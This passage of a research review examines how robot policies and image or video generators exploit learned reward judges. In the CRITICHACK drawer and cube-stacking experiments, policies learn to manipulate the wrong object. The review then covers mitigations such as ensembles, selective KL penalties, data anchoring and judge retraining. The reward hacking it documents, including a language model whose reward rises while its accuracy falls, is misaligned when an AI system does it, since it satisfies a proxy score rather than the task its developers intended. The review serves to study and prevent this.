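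In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a judge partly on failed attempts that nobody had graded. The judge, built on Qwen3-VL-4B, predicts progress and the chance of success at each frame. It was also trained to pick which of two videos better fits an instruction. Each pair combined a success with a failure, videos of two different tasks, or an ordinary video with a partly reversed one. The training set contained about a million videos from 21 kinds of robot.

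Each judge ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in unfamiliar scenes. Kendall's τ measured agreement with the true order, as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The trained reward models, Robometer and RoboReward 8B, scored 0.64 and 0.47. The frozen judges scored much lower, at 0.19 for GVL with GPT-5 mini and 0.13 for TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B. Learning from comparisons raised Robometer's score considerably. It scored 0.31 when trained on progress alone, 0.54 with comparisons that left out failed attempts, and 0.64 with failed attempts included.

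In training on a real robot, Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The experiment didn't include a frozen VLM.

### The same VLM with and without robot training

*Large Reward Models*, by Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), provides the closest controlled comparison. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-VL-8B: one to estimate progress from 0 to 1, one to judge whether the task is complete, and one to compare the current frame with an earlier one. They gave the same prompts to the original model, without fine-tuning. The training labels came from timing alone, so a frame 40% of the way through a demonstration counted as 40% progress.

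Each judge was used to train the same robot policy in simulation. Before this training, the policy succeeded 55.6% of the time, and training on the simulator's own reward raised that to 60.7%.

| Question to the judge | Untouched VLM | Fine-tuned VLM |
|---|---|---|
| How far has the task progressed? | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Which frame is closer to the goal? | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| Is the task complete? | 57.6% | 57.0% |

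Fine-tuning improved the VLM's judgments of progress and its comparisons, but not its judgments of completion. On a separate test, the untouched VLM recognised finished tasks with 69.2% accuracy, against 69.4% after fine-tuning. The untouched VLM's completion judgment, used as a reward in the same training set-up, did about as well as Robometer (57.4%) and better than RoboReward 8B (53.4%). The choice of question to ask the VLM therefore mattered about as much as fine-tuning it.

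Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Combining judgments didn't help here either, as the sum of the three fine-tuned rewards gave 55.3%, lower than any of them alone.

The results on real robots were more mixed. For each of four tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts and scored them with both versions of the progress judge. They then retrained the policy on the better attempts, copying the highest-scoring ones and discarding the worst. These are the success rates in 60 trials:

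| Task | Before retraining | Untouched VLM | Fine-tuned VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The fine-tuned judge improved results on all four tasks, while the untouched judge worsened results on two but gave the best result on the tissue task. This is good evidence that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter VLM for robotics can make it more dependable at estimating progress. The comparison doesn't test resistance to over-optimisation, because the policy learned from a fixed set of attempts and couldn't search for new ways to raise the score.

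### Have newer general VLMs caught up?

Specialised judges do worse on a broader test. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally, so guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.77, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 0.69 and RoboReward 8B 0.62.

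Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised models with their base models, and all five did worse. This supports the erosion hypothesis more directly than anything in *Diffusion-DRF*, because it compares judges before and after fine-tuning. It still doesn't show that the models lost visual understanding, since they may have learned criteria that suit only their own training sources. The general models also tended to assume success when the video was unclear, and no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on physical contact.

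A better prompt can reduce that tendency to assume success, but the tendency can be strong. In *D&A* ("Describe & Assess"), Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the task was to unfold the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. GPT-5.3 wrote a program that rewarded movement between frames, whatever the robot was doing.

Their solution uses the VLM twice. The first call describes the video without access to the instruction, but with a list of objects in the scene to name. The second call receives the description and the instruction, works out what success would look like, and scores each moment against that. With Gemini 3 Flash, this frozen judge matched Robometer and RoboReward on benchmarks. With GPT-6 Astra, it beat every other method they tested. Rewards from the method also improved policies on real robots.

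*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* provides a larger comparison, using 1,117 videos of real robots. Some of its results for recorded attempts are:

| Judge | Specially trained to score robots | Ranking of final results (Kendall's τ) | Detecting lost progress (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | no | 0.60 | 0.31 |
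| Flora-Rewarder 27B | yes | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Robometer 4B | yes | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward 4B | yes | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| TOPReward, with Qwen3-VL-8B | no | 0.08 | 0.18 |

F1 combines the share of real setbacks that a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The three large general VLMs lead on both measures, but TOPReward, which uses a smaller frozen VLM, is the worst at ranking final results. A model's strength and how it is queried seem to matter more than whether it is frozen. Gemini 3.8 Flash's ranking score falls from 0.60 to 0.27 when the frames are in GVL's shuffled order, so GVL's poor results in the Robometer comparison may understate what a frozen VLM can do.

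Specialised judges did have an advantage with one kind of mistake, responding more often than general VLMs when a robot put an object in the wrong place, though none caught more than half of these errors. The general VLMs were much more likely than usual to lower their score after a robot dropped something, but hardly more likely after a wrong placement. A policy that optimises the reward could easily learn to misplace objects, because the movement looks like success.

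### Opening more of the right drawers and more of the wrong ones

*CRITICHACK* tested what happens when a robot policy is optimised against a judge with this kind of weakness. Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They called a failed attempt a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The simulator measured both outcomes, so the results didn't depend on any judge.

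They fine-tuned a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing noise much as an image generator does. Each run used 5,040 attempts. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight frames, and its estimated probability of success was the reward. For comparison, other runs used the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. The untrained policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following amounts:

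| Reward | Success (points) | Wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's true signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer raised success and wrong-object failures by about the same amount, whereas the simulator's true signal mainly raised success. All five Robometer runs showed this pattern. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the true signal (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0).

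The published recipe adds progress scores and ends an attempt when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, that threshold would have accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. Ending attempts this way during training therefore means treating wrong-object failures as successes.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for the original policy and 120 for each reward:

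| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Judged by success rate alone, training on Robometer appears to have worked. By the definition used here, the main drawer runs show reward hacking but not over-optimisation, because the true success rate was still rising when training ended.

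### Why the accuracy test missed the problem

Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the original policy's attempts, but only 0.539, barely better than chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

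The high overall figure came from easy cases. Of the 424 failed attempts, only 72 were wrong-object failures. In the other 352, the robot usually made little progress, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Robometer's scores also barely depended on which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

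The reweighting formula introduced earlier explains why both outcomes became more common. Under weak optimisation, the change in an outcome's share is approximately

change in log share ≈ (outcome's average reward − average reward of all attempts) / β

Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, both far above the 0.32 average for all attempts, so training made both more common at the expense of attempts that achieved little. The painted numeral in the apple example scored higher than a correct image, but a mistake can become more common without outscoring success, as long as it scores higher than the policy's usual attempts.

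The stronger the optimisation, the more its result depends on which outcomes score highest. Luo and colleagues also tested a simpler policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Two runs of that policy on the drawer task did show over-optimisation. The policy concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-object failures became dominant, and success fell.

### Checking a reward before training

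This explanation leads to a simple test that needs no reinforcement learning:

1. Run the untrained policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the proposed reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The right comparison for wrong-object failures depends on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average. In the other task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, stood nearby. The untrained policy chose between the cubes by position, so learning to stack the decoy meant giving up the correct cube. The comparison in this task is therefore with successful stacks.

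When the decoy was nearly red and the correct cube was in the first position, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. The test therefore predicted that training on Robometer would make decoy stacks more common, and they rose from 20% to 69%. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position. When the correct cube was there instead, this bias favoured correct stacks, and after training, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success reached 88%.

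The test was right in all nine studies. The last column compares the change in wrong-object failures with the change under a true reward from the simulator:

| Task | Reward | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before → after | Difference from true reward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | increase* | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | increase | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
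| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | increase | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, different starting policy and layout | Robometer | increase* | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer | re-rendered Robometer | no increase | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, correct cube first | Robometer | increase | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, correct cube second | Robometer | no increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, correct cube first, two decoy colours | Robometer | no increase | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
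| Stacking, correct cube first | re-rendered Robometer | no increase | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

Luo and colleagues made the two predictions marked with an asterisk after training and the other seven before it. They also compared predictors of the change in wrong-object failures across drawer runs with the simpler policy. That change had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the overall average, but only 0.10 with the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures.

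The test needs 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for people to label by hand if no simulator is available. But someone has to decide in advance which mistake to look for. The original policy also has to make that mistake often enough to measure, so the test can't detect an exploit that appears only during training.

### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without using labels or retraining the judge. After each simulated attempt, they copied the final scene, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer back where it started, so the attempt earned little reward.

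On the original policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by only 1.9, close to the results for the true signal. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the policy no longer stacked the decoy. On the physical robot, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and had wrong-object failures in 10.8%.

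Simpler repairs failed. Re-rendering the final scene without moving anything back made no difference, so re-rendering alone didn't cause the improvement. Cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved also punished successful attempts, because the robot often nudged another drawer. Optimising less strongly only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't directly repair rewards for training on a real robot. It would also need adjusting for tasks that involve moving objects the instruction doesn't mention, such as clearing space before putting something down.

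### Would an untouched VLM have done better?

*CRITICHACK* doesn't answer this question. Its main judges, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, were both trained on robot data before Luo and colleagues froze their weights. None of the main drawer or stacking runs used a general VLM without such specialised training as the reward, so the results don't show whether that training caused the judges' weakness or failed to remove it.

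A frozen VLM may have the same problem. CLIP performed at about chance when captions differed only in spatial position, and current general VLMs often miss objects put in the wrong place. Robometer's training data included videos that didn't match the instruction, but many showed an entirely different task. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene, which would make it harder for a model to score well by recognising the action alone.

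Researchers could use the pre-training test to find out more with little compute. Robometer and RoboReward-8B both started as versions of Qwen3-VL, so they could score the same few hundred drawer attempts with the original VLMs. If wrong-object failures scored below the average for all attempts, the test would predict that training wouldn't make them more common. A full training run would then show whether the prediction held under stronger optimisation.

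### Does the wording of the instruction change the score?

A judge should give the same attempt the same score whether the instruction is "open the middle drawer" or "pull the middle drawer open". Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, with 2,390 real robot attempts and 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions. Rewording the instruction often changed a VLM's progress score substantially and could change its verdict from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably fix this, but reward models trained on robot attempts gave much more stable scores.

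If a paraphrase raises every attempt's score equally, the increase cancels out within a group, like the language prior described earlier. It can still cause trouble when a fixed threshold decides success or when training mixes different wordings. A paraphrase that changes the ranking of attempts is more serious because it changes which behaviour the policy learns.

Stability is an advantage for fine-tuned judges, but a judge can be stable because it ignores part of the instruction. If its score barely depends on which drawer the instruction names, it will give similar scores for every paraphrase of "open the middle drawer" and also for "open the upper drawer". A useful test therefore needs both paraphrases, which should not change the score, and instructions with a different target, which should.

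## What else limits exploitation, and what does each choice cost?

Developers can't remove every flaw from a judge, but they can make the flaws harder to exploit by combining several judges, limiting how the generator changes, or retraining the judge while the generator trains. Most of these protections need only a score from the judge, so they should work with either a frozen VLM or a dedicated reward model. However, nearly all published tests used dedicated models or simple detectors.

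### Combining several judges

An early test comes from language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model, but trained five proxy reward models instead of one. The five learned from the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, 25% of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between people. The researchers used the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean with a penalty for disagreement:

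reward = mean − λ × variance

Suppose one of five models scores a bad answer 3.0 and the other four score it 0.5, while all five score a good answer 0.9. The bad answer has a higher mean than the good one (1.0 against 0.9) but a lower minimum (0.5 against 0.9). The variance of its scores is 1.0, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also lowers its reward to 0.5.

When the policy chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score from several reward models prevented over-optimisation, as did penalising disagreement between them. Averaging their scores failed to prevent it when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning was harder to control, and the first two methods prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

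As with scores on several dimensions, the benefit of an ensemble depends on the judges making different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the judges' errors average out to zero, the policy approaches the best achievable result as the ensemble grows, with a shortfall of order 1/√n for n judges. If the judges share a bias, the policy converges on whatever their biased average score favours. Judges fine-tuned from one VLM are likely to share some biases.

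Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school arithmetic, and the reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to "Yes". Three were frozen models from other developers, and the fourth was the model in training. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging was the weakest way to combine scores in Coste and colleagues' tests, so using the lowest of the four scores might have delayed the fall in accuracy.

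Results for images are similar. Hong and colleagues found that combining rewards only partly reduced hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that using several rewards delayed hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still come to dominate during a long training run. Each extra judge also adds computation for every image. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation because their members share one backbone and differ only in their reward heads or LoRA adapters, but members that share more of the model are probably more likely to make the same mistakes.

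### Penalising only the suspicious images

An ordinary KL penalty discourages improvements as well as exploits. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, instead apply the penalty to only about 10% of images, those whose reward looks suspiciously high. The generator trains on one main reward, and two small scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, provide a check:

suspicion = share of the batch beaten on the main reward − average share beaten on the two checks

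If an image beats 95% of the batch on the main reward but only 20% and 30% on the checks, its suspicion score is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An image that beats 95% on the main reward and 80% and 90% on the checks scores only 0.10 and probably isn't penalised.

GARDO also replaces the penalty's reference model with the current generator once the generator has changed by a set amount, or after 100 updates. To keep the images varied, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from DINO, a general-purpose image model. This gives more weight to good images that differ from the others, without rewarding bad images for being unusual.

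He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval score for 2,000 steps and used HPSv3, which played no part in training, as one of several outside measures:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality but slowed learning. GARDO learned as much as the unpenalised run and avoided most of that run's loss in HPSv3. The variety bonus accounts for part of this protection, since the HPSv3 score was 8.61 without it. Longer training still lowered quality somewhat. On a task that rewarded legible lettering, going from 600 to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51.

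GARDO may miss distortions that all its scorers fail to detect. One of them, Aesthetic Score, did worse than chance on Hong and colleagues' distorted images. In the GARDO paper, He and colleagues also leave open whether the method is practical for video, where the extra scorers need more compute.

Moving the reference is also risky, because each reset lets the generator drift a little further. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a different training method that also moves the reference. When the reference followed the generator too quickly, the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which still satisfied the lettering reward.

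Zhu and colleagues therefore slow the moving reference and add a penalty for departing from the fixed original model. The penalty's weight is proportional to the reward, so it is three times as large for an image scoring 0.9 as for one scoring 0.3. With GenEval as the reward, the generator reached 0.93, and all five outside measures of quality and preference ended higher than they started. GARDO's main results always combine resets with the selective penalty, so they don't show how safe the resets would be alone.

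### Anchoring the generator to data

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different weakness in the KL penalty. The penalty compares the generator's denoising steps with those the original model would take, using the generator's own samples. This comparison becomes unreliable once the generator produces half-denoised videos unlike anything in the original model's training data. In one run with a large penalty, the measured KL divergence stayed stable while noise textures spread through the videos.

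Their method, DDRL, drops this penalty and brings back the original training objective. In simplified form, it minimises

loss = denoising error on data − advantage × log-probability of the generated sample

The first term trains the generator to stay good at denoising ordinary clips, while the second favours high-scoring samples. These clips can be real or generated by the original model before training. DDRL doesn't need a copy of the original model in memory.

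The ideal result has the same form as the formula for the ordinary penalty, with the data distribution in place of the starting policy:

π(x) ∝ p_data(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Anchoring to data should keep outputs realistic. But like the KL penalty, it doesn't correct the judge's ranking, so a realistic picture with a "4" painted in it could still rank highest.

Ye and colleagues trained two Cosmos2.5 video generators, with 2 and 14 billion parameters, on scores from VideoAlign or VBench, an earlier version of VBench-2.0. Fifteen researchers compared about 9,600 pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each video. DDRL beat the original generator and two competing methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, in all 24 comparisons, by 3 to 23 percentage points.

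Ranking the methods by reward alone would have given a different result from human preference. For text-to-video with the smaller generator, DanceGRPO reached a VideoAlign score of 0.715 and DDRL reached 0.604, yet people preferred DDRL by 10.5 points. DanceGRPO raised the average, but its prompt-matching score fell by 16%. DDRL improved all three of VideoAlign's scores.

DDRL also worked with synthetic data. Ye and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce legible text, with the original model's images as the anchor. Text accuracy reached 0.823, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.845, but people preferred DDRL's images by 22.1 points.

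The main video runs lasted only 128 iterations. Doubling that for DDRL didn't reduce people's preference for its videos, but much longer runs could still reveal exploits. The experiments used about a million GPU-hours in total. When a generator's denoising error on data had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked, so a rise in this error might serve as a warning sign that needs no human ratings.

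### Should the judge keep learning?

All these methods keep the judge fixed while the generator trains against it. *The Image as Its Own Reward* retrains the judge during the run. Its method, Adv-GRPO, uses the judge to score a set of good reference images and compares their average score with that of the generated images. If the generated images score higher, the method treats this as a sign of hacking and trains the judge to score the references higher and the generated images lower. When the judge is PickScore, this training updates only the last two layers of its image encoder.

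Adv-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78, while ordinary Flow-GRPO raised it to 22.82. Human raters preferred the Adv-GRPO images for quality in 70.0% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO, so training with the updated judge produced better pictures at nearly the same score. However, the updates didn't fully remove PickScore's tendency to reduce image quality.

The paper also reports an 85.3% win rate for aesthetics on the lettering task. For this result, the researchers added a reward for similarity to the reference images instead of updating the judge, because the program that reads the text has no weights to retrain in this way.

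A second version keeps DINO's pretrained weights fixed and trains a small head to tell reference images from generated ones, using DINO features of the whole image and of random patches. The head gets ten updates for each generator update. Raters preferred the resulting images to the original generator's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. Against a generator trained on fixed DINO similarity, the method won 66.3% of comparisons for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics. The GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69, although neither was used as the reward.

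The references came from Qwen-Image, another generator, so some of the improvement may be due to imitating its images. Imitation alone doesn't explain the result, because fine-tuning directly on reference images did worse, losing more than 70% of comparisons for both quality and aesthetics. A judge trained this way learns what resembles the references, which is not always what users want. As few as 200 reference images reached the same DINO similarity.

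Updating a judge can also fail. *AdvDMD* (2026), which uses a similar judge for fast image generators, warns that the judge needs enough updates to stay calibrated. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, tested a fixed judge and an updated one on the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B. Their judge scores the generator's compressed, partly denoised representation directly, without decoding it into pixels. These are some of the VBench results:

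| Judge | Step | Amount of movement | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 68.1 | 81.4 |
| Fixed | 500 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| Updated, without anchors | 300 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| Updated, without anchors | 750 | 19.4 | 73.4 |
| Updated, with anchors | 600 | 86.7 | 84.1 |

Without anchors, the updated judge helped at first, but the generator then learned to make almost motionless videos. CoRe adds several safeguards. The judge learns to score good real clips above both generated clips and poor real clips, so looking real isn't enough for a high score. The generator gets no extra reward for scoring above the matching real clip. It also continues to train on real videos, and an extra term keeps its internal features close to those of real videos.

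The evidence for the full method is less clear than the table suggests. The paper's appendix, which lists results for every run, includes two runs with these safeguards. Their averages across the six scores are 81.0 and 81.4, no better than before training. The run that averaged 84.1 isn't listed. The collapse without anchors is better documented, because it occurred at both learning rates.

### Repairing a known flaw

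Once developers know how a generator exploits a dedicated reward model, they can label examples of the exploit and retrain the reward model on them, as *CRITICHACK* recommends for robots. The new data must be varied, or the reward model may get worse, as Lee and colleagues' robot judge did when they left the artificial failures out of its training data.

Retraining can also weaken a judge's general understanding. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su and colleagues tested visual understanding at several points while training a VLM on preferences. Understanding fell much further when they used a standard reward head than when they trained the VLM's own answer probabilities. The second method preserved most of the understanding but predicted people's preferences less well. This is more direct evidence for the erosion hypothesis than *Diffusion-DRF* offers, but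 it doesn't show that a generator would exploit the weakened judge sooner.

Developers can't use labelled failures to update a frozen judge's weights, so they have to reword its prompt, give it more questions or replace it. Rewording can work well, as the ArtifactReward prompt shows, and takes few labels. But a prompt can't supply an ability that the VLM lacks, and telling GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial changes barely helped. When rewording isn't enough, developers may need a stronger VLM, which usually costs more to run.

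A small trained head on fixed pretrained weights, as in the DINO judge, may be a compromise. The judge counts as a dedicated reward model because it was trained to score, but developers can retrain or discard the head without damaging the pretrained features. Whichever repair they choose, they can test it first by rescoring a few hundred outputs from the untrained policy, as in the *CRITICHACK* check, to see whether the known failure still earns too much reward.

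### What does each judge cost?

The table compares the main costs of six judges:

| Judge | Preference labels | Judge training | Size of judge | Gradient through the judge | Real references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 (dedicated) | 1.17 million comparisons | all weights | 7B | optional | none |
| VideoAlign (dedicated) | 182,000 comparisons | yes | 2B | optional | none |
| PromptEcho (frozen) | none | none | up to 32B | no | none |
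| *Diffusion-DRF* (frozen) | none | none | 7B | yes, plus the decoder and four denoising steps | a matching clip for each of 5,077 captions |
| *The Image as Its Own Reward*, DINO version | none | small head, throughout the run | DINOv2 | no | none, but at least 200 generated reference images |
| *CoRe* | pairs of good and poor clips | small head, throughout the run | part of the 1.3B generator | yes, for one denoising step | real clips |

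For a dedicated model, labels and training are mostly one-off costs, and other developers can reuse the result. Running the judge costs money for every output. A 32-billion-parameter judge needs roughly 16 times as much computation per token as a 2-billion-parameter one, so a frozen VLM that saves on labels can cost more over many training runs. Scoring can require a lot of hardware even with smaller judges. Ye and colleagues used a separate server with 512 GPUs to run their reward models.

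Memory becomes a problem when the gradient passes through the judge, because training has to store or recompute the intermediate values of both the judge and the model being trained. A simple implementation of *Diffusion-DRF* ran out of GPU memory, so the researchers limited the number of frames and denoising steps, used a lighter video decoder, and recomputed values instead of storing them. Training still used 16 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, at one video per GPU, and took 3.2 times as many GPU-hours as the VideoAlign run.

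Judges that work on the generator's compressed representation avoid much of this computation. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) presents one that performs about as well as leading VLMs on image benchmarks with far less computation. CoRe needed about 8 GPU-hours for a full run. But judges of this kind may be easier to exploit. When the CoRe researchers trained a generator against a fixed version of their judge without any anchor, its videos began to blur by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

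### Which protection addresses which failure?

If outputs become unrealistic, the most direct remedy is to anchor the generator to data, and a KL penalty can at least slow the decline. If they become too similar, developers can use GARDO's variety bonus. If an exploit fools only one judge, the remedy is to add a second judge with different weaknesses. If the generator exploits small pixel changes it finds through the reward's gradient, developers can flatten the reward, as in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, or train on the scores alone, without using the gradient.

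A realistic but wrong output, such as a picture with three apples instead of four, is harder to prevent because it resembles the data, and judges that miss the same mistake will all accept it. Preventing it requires new information about the mistake, which can come from labelled examples for a dedicated model, a more specific question for a frozen one, or an object detector that counts the apples. In simulated robot tasks, resetting the objects that the instruction doesn't mention can remove the false reward.

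If a reward model becomes unreliable because the generator's outputs no longer resemble the data the reward model was trained on, updating the reward model during the run can help, provided that good and bad examples keep its scores in line with quality. Developers can also stop training before the damage becomes serious, whatever its cause, but only if they track quality with human ratings or a measure that the generator isn't trained on.
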